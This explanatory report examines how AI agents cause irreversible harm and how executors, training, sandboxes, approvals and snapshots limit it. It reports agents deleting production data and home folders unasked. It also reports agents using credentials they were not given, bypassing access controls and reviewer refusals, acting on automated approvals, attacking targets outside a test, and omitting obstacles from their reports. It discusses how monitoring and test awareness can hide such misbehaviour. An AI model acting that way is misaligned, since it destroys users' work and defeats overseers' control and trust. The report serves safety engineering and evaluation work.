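In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a hard limit into a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposes the rover's next action, and a separate program called the executor allows or blocks it.

The executor marks each precondition of an action as true, false or undecided. It lets the rover take a reversible action unless a precondition is marked false, so the rover may act on a guess that an undecided precondition is true. It permits an irreversible action only after verifying every precondition. If some are undecided, it works out the quickest set of checks that will settle them in time. The rover may act on the same guess only once; if the attempt fails, it has to check before relying on that guess again.

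Only measurements can establish whether a precondition holds. The executor passes the base's inventory to the language model as a list of suggestions and never treats it as fact. After each action, sensor readings may confirm the effect, contradict it or leave it uncertain, for example because a shelf is out of the camera's view.

In one mission, a power unit has shut down. The rover resets it, but it shuts down again within seconds because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare doesn't work. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one would permanently damage its connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth. An answer takes about 308 seconds, nearly all of it for human review, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon, breaking the link.

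The rover asks for approval and, while it waits, takes the failed module out of the dead unit, a step it can reverse. Once Earth agrees, the rover moves a good module from a live unit to the dead one and resets that unit, which restores power. Approval is one of the preconditions, so the executor needs no separate rule for it. If Earth refuses, or if no answer could arrive before Earth sets, the rover stops in what Huang and colleagues call a *certified hold*. The executor then names the blocked action and can prove that, using only verified knowledge, nobody could safely carry it out during the rest of the mission.

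#### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues proved that the rover never takes an irreversible action when any of its preconditions is false, however bad the language model's plans or the inventory are. The executor starts with true facts, and each later measurement either adds a true fact or leaves the matter undecided, so everything marked as verified is true. The executor permits an irreversible action only when every precondition is verified, so all of them must hold.

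The proof holds only if the initial facts and every measurement that gives a definite answer are correct. Actions must also change only what their descriptions list. Anything that can change by itself must be monitored constantly, and nothing may change between the last reading and the action. The guarantee covers the preconditions of actions, not the harm they do. The repair permanently damages a connector even when everything goes well, so somebody on Earth has to decide whether the power is worth the damage.

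#### The results

Huang and colleagues compared their rule with two older ones, a cautious rule that requires verified preconditions for every action and an optimistic rule that always lets the rover act on guesses. They call an irreversible action hazardous if at least one of its preconditions was false. The first row of the table comes from fast simulations in which all observations were correct and a search program replaced the language model. The other rows come from 27 detailed simulations per rule on the nine harder missions.

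| | Mixed rule | Cautious rule | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a hazardous action | 0 of 21,000 | 0 of 21,000 | 7% |
| Successful runs | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median time, relative to the fastest run on the same mission | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median time in seconds | 991 | 1,098 | 801 |

In some of the 21,000 trials, the researchers had sabotaged every plan with an irreversible action, and in others every inventory entry was false. Under the optimistic rule, hazardous actions usually occurred because the rover had never checked the precondition.

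Guessing on reversible actions saved time without making the rover less safe. Under both the mixed and cautious rules, the rover spent 39.9 seconds on checks before irreversible actions. The cautious rule added 21 checks before reversible ones, which took only 69 seconds in total but required many extra movements. It also left the rover stuck in some trials when the rover did not know whether it was holding anything, because it needed an empty gripper to read a label and a verified free shelf to put down any object it held.

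The optimistic rule took less time, especially in a delivery where the inventory had the items' locations mixed up. Reading the serial number takes 5.7 seconds, but under the mixed rule the rover had already picked the item up, so it had to put it down, read the label and pick it up again, which took about eight minutes. These times exclude the language model's thinking, which added a median of about 12 minutes per run under the mixed rule.

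In 58 detailed runs under the mixed rule, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times unprompted, and the researchers inserted four more. The executor held back all 23. Under the optimistic rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of the eight, it put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo fell to the ground, where the rover could not pick it up.

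The mixed rule also let the rover deal with surprises. With it, the rover completed 20 of 21 runs across seven missions with unforeseen faults, while two conventional systems with prepared procedures or models completed none of the missions. After engineers rewrote the conventional systems for six of those missions, one completed four and the other six. On ordinary deliveries, though, the conventional systems took less than half as long.

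### What clean trials can show

Zero failures in 21,000 trials sounds conclusive, but a rare failure can easily stay hidden. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trials cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

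| Limit per run | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

The 21,000 lunar trials show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 7,000, which isn't enough to show that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is met. That figure is an average over 21 combinations of planning and inventory errors. Each combination had 1,000 trials, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 330. Five of the nine harder missions never required an irreversible action, so trials without failures on those missions are not evidence of restraint. The 58 detailed runs on their own could not rule out a failure rate of 5%.

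If the agent fails once, testers need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same limit of 1 in 10,000. They also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good enough can pass an unsafe agent.

The amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also rejected the popular shortcut of combining several separately written programs and assuming that they fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 1 dangerous action in 100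 will together miss 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same kind of action, adding the second monitor barely reduces the number missed.

A limit on risk also has to account for repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers harm that takes an agent several steps to cause. Suppose there are four steps, and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that the risk of harm is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

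Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, even if a single try would usually look safe. They used the ten riskiest requests to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such a forecast is a useful warning before release, but with a possible tenfold error, it can't show that an agent meets a limit. It also depends on users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

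### What a proof adds

The lunar trials with correct observations were designed to meet the proof's main condition, so a hazardous action in one of them would have indicated a fault in the program or the simulation. The proof covers far more cases than any number of trials could, including plans that nobody has thought of. It would still hold if a new language model were used, but testers would have to repeat their trials.

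It is uncertain whether the conditions hold, but engineers can test some of them directly. In the detailed simulations, 40 of 5,537 sensor values (0.72%) were wrong. Huang and colleagues then added random errors to the fast simulations. They saw no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. By the rule of three, the 5,000 trials without a hazardous action exclude only hazardous action rates above about 1 in 1,700.

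Knowing the sensors' error rate allows a better estimate. Suppose that 1 delivery stand in 100 is occupied when the rover arrives. The rover's readings of serial plates, which also tell it whether a stand is free, were wrong 0.57% of the time. If these errors are unrelated to whether the stand is occupied, the rover puts cargo on an occupied stand in 0.01 × 0.0057 of its deliveries, or about 1 in 17,500. That would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the error rate comes from 4,709 readings instead of 30,000 complete missions. But multiplying the two rates assumes independence, which Harrison and North also questioned in the contamination formula. If poor light makes the rover miss objects on a stand, the readings are wrong mostly when the stand is occupied, and the true risk could be many times higher. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested this case, because they drew their errors independently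 and kept the Sun at a constant height.

Other conditions depend on human judgement. The engineers had to recognise that removing a live module is irreversible and list everything that must be true beforehand. If the module also powered a heater that nobody had listed, the executor would verify every listed precondition and still let the rover switch the heater off.

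## Training and testing language-model agents to avoid destructive actions

The lunar rover could take an irreversible action only after checking preconditions that engineers had written down. An agent that works on a computer can run any command a programmer can, and nobody has listed the preconditions for each one. Its developers rely mostly on the language model's judgement, which they shape through written instructions and training. They also put protections around the model in case its judgement fails.

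Such an agent has two parts that news reports sometimes confuse. The *model* decides what to do and writes the commands. The *product* is the program around it, which runs the commands, limits what they can reach and decides when to ask the user. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex are products, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are models. When an agent destroys data, the fault may lie with either part or with the outside service that carried out the deletion.

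### Three cases from 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live production database those companies depend on. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it also deleted the backups stored with the database.

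In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how an agent deleted a database the company hosted, though nobody had asked it to. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and judged deletion a reasonable step. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion request. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also issues narrower ones. Someone who deletes a storage volume on Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it, but Railway carried out requests from programs immediately.

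The backups disappeared from view along with the database, and PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself, but Railway recovered all the data. PocketOS could not have counted on that recovery, because when another customer lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes Railway's post as an admission of some responsibility. That seems fair, since Railway's interface gave PocketOS no way to reverse the agent's bad decision.

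In the second case, developers reported in the week of 14 July that OpenAI's new model GPT-5.6 Sol was deleting things nobody had asked it to delete. Vaughan (2026) collected the reports in *The Agentic Blast Radius*. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer lost nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted.

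Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, investigated a handful of reports and posted an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and switched off its protections. The model tried to point `$HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but deleted the personal folder by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the model changed the variable in one session and cleaned up in another, where `$HOME` still had its old value. Files deleted this way do not go to the trash, so the user usually needs a backup to recover them.

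Some reports garbled this explanation. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says the model cleared the variable, which by itself would destroy nothing. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) describes a clean-up routine that ran in the wrong place, which suggests a fault in a fixed part of the product. In Sottiaux's account, the model wrote a wrong command and the product ran it. This is harder to fix than a faulty routine, which programmers can repair once, because a model can make the same kind of mistake in many ways. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes another such mistake, from November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`, which is also shorthand for the user's personal folder, so when the agent tried to remove the stray folder, it removed the personal one.

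Sottiaux's explanation does not obviously cover Lemos's database, since deleting a personal folder would not normally affect a production database. OpenAI had already seen its model overreach in other ways. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published on 9 July, describes a user at the company who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers). When the model could not find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost, and stopped when the user objected.

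In the third case, the model ran a deletion command unintentionally. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex to audit records of earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command that ran a record file as a program instead of reading it as text. The file began with the model's safety instructions, which quoted a command that the model must never run because it deletes the user's personal folder. The computer executed the quoted command. Codex had also suppressed error messages, so nothing revealed the mistake during the deletion. Better judgement about irreversible actions would not have helped, because the command was meant only to read the file.

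### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions. It argues that mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone, so pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. This is close to the reasoning behind option value. But Anthropic also recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, for instance by making choices that are easy to reverse and continuing with other work after asking a question. If Claude cannot do the task within the limits set for it, it should report that rather than get round them.

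OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 versions require the model to weigh the potential harm of a wrong assumption against the burden on the user's time. It should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. Before a long or expensive task that is hard to interrupt or may have side effects, it should clear up any serious doubt about what the user wants.

Both documents leave the decision to the model's judgement, and neither gives a threshold such as the 3.3% in the deletion example. OpenAI adds a more specific *confirmation policy*, which lists actions an agent must get the user's approval for before taking, such as certain messages and purchases. The policy is part of the text the model receives before the user's request, so OpenAI can change it without retraining, and developers who build on the model can write their own version.

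Clear instructions do not guarantee compliance. According to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov gave Anthropic's Claude Cowork permission to delete only temporary Office files while tidying a desktop, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. OpenAI attributes much of its coding agents' misbehaviour to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively, treating any action as allowed unless it was unambiguously forbidden. Users cannot forbid everything, just as the robot's designers could not list everything in the room.

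### Training and its scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) explains why deletion is a particular risk for coding agents. Harmless-sounding requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to delete files or overwrite a shared project. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the task.

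OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and the model received a reward if it got through the task without reverting them. OpenAI also instructed Codex to clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing. The training resembles an impact penalty because the agent learns from a score. But the score covers one kind of harm that OpenAI had already identified, so the training did not have to measure impact in general.

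By April, OpenAI was also training models to undo their own work after a long task while leaving the user's work alone. This is the problem that Waghmare and Sufi found when they restored a file that a colleague had since changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Avoiding destructive actions | Preserving the user's work while undoing its own | Undoing its own work perfectly |
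|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The training against conflicting edits seems to have worked, since the first score rose from 0.76 to 0.88. The improvement did not carry over to undoing work, where GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 did far better after training on undoing work, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in more than 40% of these deliberately difficult cases.

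An agent could get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing. The GPT-5.6 card adds a second score that counts only runs in which the model completed the task correctly and left the user's data alone. OpenAI put user changes in the workspace to make this hard.

| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Avoided it and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
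| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie on the combined score, but GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. When it didn't overwrite data, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. This small gain offsets the extra overwrites in the combined score, but the trade-off would be a bad one for a user without backups. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

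OpenAI had also made the task harder for GPT-5.6 by training it to act more independently and to work without the extra cautionary prompts that earlier models received in testing and in use. In simulations of the model's use inside the company, OpenAI found more serious overreach than with GPT-5.5, though still at a low rate. It suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent, which helps an agent finish hard tasks but can also make it look for ways past the user's limits. The effects were stronger when instructions emphasised persistence.

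None of these scores counts needless questions. OpenAI also tests whether a model handles confirmations properly when it operates a computer, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for payments, 0.99 for important messages and 0.93 for other cases. The confirmation scores have hardly changed since GPT-5.2. Another test covers agents that avoid work by asking for permission when the task is already clear. OpenAI uses it to check whether a monitor can recognise this behaviour from the model's written reasoning, not to measure how often users have to answer needless questions.

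### After the July deletions

According to Techzine, Sottiaux promised to update the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer more users toward safer permission settings and add further safeguards. Renascence, citing the news site The Decoder, reported that by 20 August Codex checked the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous summary, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse variables such as `$HOME` and trained the model further against destructive behaviour. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are consistent with Sottiaux's promises.

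Checking the target of a deletion is the most direct remedy, because it works even if the model makes the same mistake again. But it may miss a deletion that isn't in the command itself. In the Windows case, Codex issued a command to run a file that contained the deletion, so a check of the command alone would have found nothing to stop.

OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes throughout the model's training, from how OpenAI chose the initial texts to how it later graded the model's behaviour. OpenAI trained the model to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy, then tested it in simulated workplace programs for email, browsing, sales and project management. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and the tasks contained similar-looking items that an agent could confuse,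 but each task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models caused various kinds of harm, with and without the policy.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
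| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The rows evidently cover different sets of tasks, since one figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is higher than its overall rate. Giving the older model a written policy reduced the rate of destructive actions to zero, as did new training. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better on most of the other rows, even without the policy.

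Destructive action is only one of the categories that involve irreversible harm. A company can't take back leaked data or an unauthorised message once an outsider has read it, and a payment may be hard to recover. With the policy in place, GPT-6 Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases and leaked data in 4.5%. A company that looked only at the zero rate for destructive actions would miss these failures. That rate is also hard to interpret without the number of runs.

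The published results do not include how many tasks the models finished or how often they stopped to ask for permission. An agent that asked at every step could do very well on this test. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but that finding concerns sensitive topics, not unnecessary pauses in routine work.

#### Replaying real work

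To estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI replays tasks that its employees have already given to Codex. It keeps the conversation up to a certain point and has a new model produce the next turn. Another language model, with access to a copy of the code, simulates the results of commands, so a deletion in the replay does no real harm. A monitor then rates the new model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader plan against the user's intentions.

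In 54,218 replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or about one in 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or about one in 740. Neither received a flag at level 4. The difference is too large to be chance, but at the newer model's rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would still see about six flags at level 3 daily.

These flags cover many kinds of overreach, so the halving does not show that deletions became half as common. None of the four examples that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra involved a deletion. In them, the model used a secret key it had not been given, changed a safeguard, bypassed access controls and granted another agent excessive permissions. But the new model searched for credentials more often, and the PocketOS deletion began when an agent found and used a token. Replays also do not measure whether the model would have finished its work or asked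 unnecessary questions.

The result also depends on how openly a model reasons, because the monitor judges its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which helped a monitor catch them. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning generally reveals less about its misbehaviour, so some of the drop in flags could come from weaker monitoring. This is probably a minor problem for deletions, since OpenAI found that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, a highly destructive action is incriminating enough by itself.

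Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned this, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes suspicion of a test a less likely explanation for the difference, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

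The UK's AI Security Institute got worse results when it looked for harmful behavior in GPT-6 Astra, which had scored zero on several of OpenAI's own tests. It gave the model difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to plant malicious code in software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

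OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports fewer improper actions in the simulated workplace and about the same results as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, the new models were less likely to mention obstacles they had met, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Such omissions can hinder recovery, because a user who isn't told that a file is missing may not look for it until the last backup has expired.

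Users have continued to report damage. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger complained that GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, wrecked a server it was supposed to restart, which cost more than $10,000. One complaint cannot show how common such failures are, but it is a reason to keep protections around the model despite the good test scores.

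### Protections around the model

A *sandbox* restricts what an agent's commands can access, regardless of the model's goal. Codex uses one by default. On OpenAI's servers, the agent runs in its own isolated environment without internet access. On a user's machine, the sandbox blocks internet access and changes to files outside the current project. Either version should have stopped the command that Codex ran by accident on Windows, which deleted the user's personal folder.

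Vaughan found no report of a July deletion with the sandbox on or in a mode that requires approval, and concluded that the sandbox had always been necessary. The reports alone are weak evidence, because nobody has counted how many people used each mode without losing anything. The stronger argument is that the sandbox blocks such commands mechanically. But users have reasons to loosen it. OpenAI first offered its online version of Codex without internet access, then made access available because agents often need to download software. A sandbox also doesn't protect files inside the project, and an agent with internet access and a token can delete data on somebody else's computer.

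*Approval* leaves the decision to a person. In the automatic mode described in OpenAI's documentation, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project on its own, but asks before it changes files elsewhere or uses the internet. It also always asks before using an outside tool labelled as destructive, even if the tool is also labelled as read-only. This rule relies on labels supplied by the tool itself, which can easily be wrong, as Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes showed. The request sent to Railway was an ordinary web request with no label, so only the rule about internet access could have caught it.

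People also get tired of answering permission requests. OpenAI therefore offers *auto-review*, in which a second model examines certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can refuse them. The agent may then look for a safer way or give up. In a test that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra did neither. But when the obstacle came from its environment, such as an "access denied" message, GPT-6 Astra looked for a way past it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that these were mostly low-stakes situations.

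Asking for approval helps only if the agent waits for a person to answer. In the UK institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. A product can prevent this by holding the action until a person responds, as the lunar executor did with requests to Earth.

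If a person approves a mistaken change, a *snapshot*, a saved copy of earlier files, can still be used to undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that gives the computer's storage more of the control over agents' changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it completed as many tasks as before and interrupted users less. Few other results count both finished work and interruptions, and this one suggests that better ways to undo changes can reduce the need for questions. Snapshots must be kept out of the agent's reach, though, and restoring one may erase a colleague's later work. They also cannot undo an email or a payment.

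*Delayed deletion* is useful because the agent does not have to recognise that its action is dangerous. Abdelwahab sums up Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". With the new 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion itself, because rental companies notice immediately when their booking system stops working. But 48 hours is too short for records that people seldom open. The delay also does not protect against an agent that overwrites database entries without deleting the volume, and customers would still lose hours of work.

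Railway also recommends separate environments for testing and production, and tokens that reach only one project. A narrower token limits the damage an agent can do with it, but a token covering the project that contained the PocketOS database would not have protected that database. An agent with a fixed set of tools can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the three virtual machines, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that such an agent cannot go rogue.

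None of these methods can fully undo actions that affect outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. Most of these actions happened when a model worked around a restriction. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Restoring a snapshot of Anthropic's own computers could not have withdrawn the tip. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, but it took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called unacceptable. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This prevents such accidents, but its tests must now rely on simulated websites, which a model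 may suspect are not real.

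## Applying planetary protection's methods to a software agent

Sandboxes, snapshots and approvals each stop some kinds of damage, but a company still has to decide which jobs need which protection. Space agencies have made similar decisions about their missions for six decades. Little published work connects the two fields. Huang and colleagues' lunar rover follows flight rules, but these protect a power supply rather than a celestial body. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) put a language model in control of a simulated spacecraft at Saturn's moon Enceladus, but only to test whether it could carry out the mission. Nobody seems to have applied planetary protection's rules to software agents, so the design below is this report's own proposal. It has not been tested in practice, and the tests here use known incidents where possible and invented numbers elsewhere.

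Suppose a company rents out construction machinery. Its agent maintains customer and invoice records, deletes outdated ones, publishes prices on the website and pays suppliers. Mistakes in publishing and paying are the hardest to undo.

### Classify the job, not just the command

COSPAR's categories depend on both the destination and the task. Under NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), a project that requests a category must describe the following:

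- the target and the location on it
- any other worlds along the route
- the spacecraft and how it will operate
- any secondary payload that can propel itself
- what will happen at the end of the mission

If any of this changes later, the project has to obtain its category again.

Each item has a counterpart for the agent. A job description would name the tables and accounts that the agent will change, and any other systems that the job affects on the way, such as a calendar that emails customers. It would list the agent's tools and any further agents that it may start, which resemble payloads with their own engines. It would also cover what remains afterwards, including running programs and passwords. The company could then sort its jobs like this:

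| Job | Main danger | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete expired website sessions | None that matters | The agent acts alone |
| Delete duplicate customer records | Two "duplicates" are different people | The agent saves a copy first |
| Find out why the company paid some invoices twice | Loss of evidence | The agent works only on a copy |
| Publish this week's prices | A confidential discount becomes public | A separate program checks the page first |
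| Pay a known supplier | Wrong amount | The agent acts alone up to a limit |
| Pay a new account | Fraud | A person phones the supplier first |

An agent might use the same delete command in any of the first three jobs, so a label attached to the command would be the same for all three.

In the PocketOS case, a description of the agent's job would not have named the production database, so deleting it would have required a new category. But Railway would have accepted the token the agent had found, whatever the description said. For such a scheme to work, the category must therefore determine which credentials the agent receives, and the agent must not be able to access any others.

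Strict categories can also shift work to the wrong place. Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy*, spoke to more than 50 people with an interest in the rules. Critics among them complained that mission planners may choose a less interesting site to avoid the cost of stricter protection. Similarly, an agent that faces a delay whenever it changes the customer table might put its corrections in a separate file that nobody reads. The company would see no safety incidents while its data became less accurate, so it also has to check that the agent does its jobs properly.

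### Protect the evidence during an investigation

COSPAR sets much stricter spore limits for Mars landers that look for living organisms than for ordinary landers. NASA explains on an archived page that as instruments become more sensitive, engineers also have to control non-biological organic contamination. In the company, the comparable job is investigating the double payments, where the duplicate invoices that the agent normally removes as clutter are evidence.

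An agent can destroy evidence just by reading, so forbidding deletion isn't enough. Suppose the payment system keeps only its latest 10,000 log entries and normally writes 400 a day, so the log goes back 25 days. If the agent's queries add 6,000 entries in one afternoon, only 4,000 older ones remain. The log then goes back only ten days, and the record of a double payment made twelve days ago is gone. Under a scheme that classes reading as having no effect, the agent would not have needed permission for those queries.

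The company can avoid the problem by copying the log and the tables before the agent starts, which nobody can do with Mars. The agent should also list everything it writes, so that later investigators can separate its traces from older ones. Some lunar missions must give NASA a similar list of the organic materials they carry. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, describe these lists as a rough record to help future scientists interpret their findings. They add that lunar missions are becoming more numerous and complex, which raises doubts about the value of this reporting. A company that required a list for every routine job would have the same doubts, so it should require one only for investigations.

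Somebody still has to recognise that a job is an investigation. If a manager asks the agent to "tidy up the double invoices", the job may fall under the rules for ordinary cleaning. The company could apply the stricter rules to any record involved in an open complaint or dispute, however the request is worded.

### Allow a fixed procedure or a calculated risk

Cowing reported that COSPAR's planetary protection panel wants to let Mars missions either follow the existing rules or calculate their own risk. The company could offer its engineers the same choice. A fixed procedure for deleting duplicate customer records might require a person to approve each deletion, which is impractical if the agent makes 2,000 a month. NASA has a similar difficulty, since Benardini and colleagues consider its current fixed requirements insufficient for crewed missions and very large robotic ones.

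The engineers could instead calculate how many records the company will lose for good each month:

$$L = N \times e \times u$$

Here $N$ is the number of deletions, $e$ is the share that are wrong, and $u$ is the share of wrong deletions that nobody notices before the saved copy expires. Suppose 1 deletion in 200 is wrong, or ten a month. If the company keeps copies for 30 days and people notice 60% of the mistakes in that time, it loses four records a month. If it keeps them for 400 days, long enough to include annual tasks, and people notice 98%, it loses one record every five months, a twentieth as many, even though the agent's error rate is unchanged.

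The result depends heavily on $u$, much as the Coleman-Sagan formula depends on the chance that a microbe grows. The company can at least estimate $u$ from how often people open old records. But engineers who are free to choose $u$ could make almost any job pass.

In November 2018, fourteen outside experts helped NASA refine a disputed risk calculation for Europa Clipper. According to NASA (2019), the revised calculation showed that the mission met its limit of 1 in 10,000. Better information can justify such a revision, but a team that may keep revising its assumptions will eventually find some that pass. The company should therefore have an outsider approve the inputs before anyone calculates the result.

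A fixed procedure can also keep working when the agent malfunctions. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) reports that NASA lost contact with its Mars orbiter MAVEN on 6 December 2025. MAVEN complies with planetary protection rules because its builders made it clean enough, so its compliance doesn't depend on anyone being able to steer it. Similarly, a saved copy protects a record however the agent behaves, whereas an error rate measured last month may be useless after the model changes. The company could therefore require a copy in every case and let engineers calculate only how long to keep it.

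### Measure the result independently

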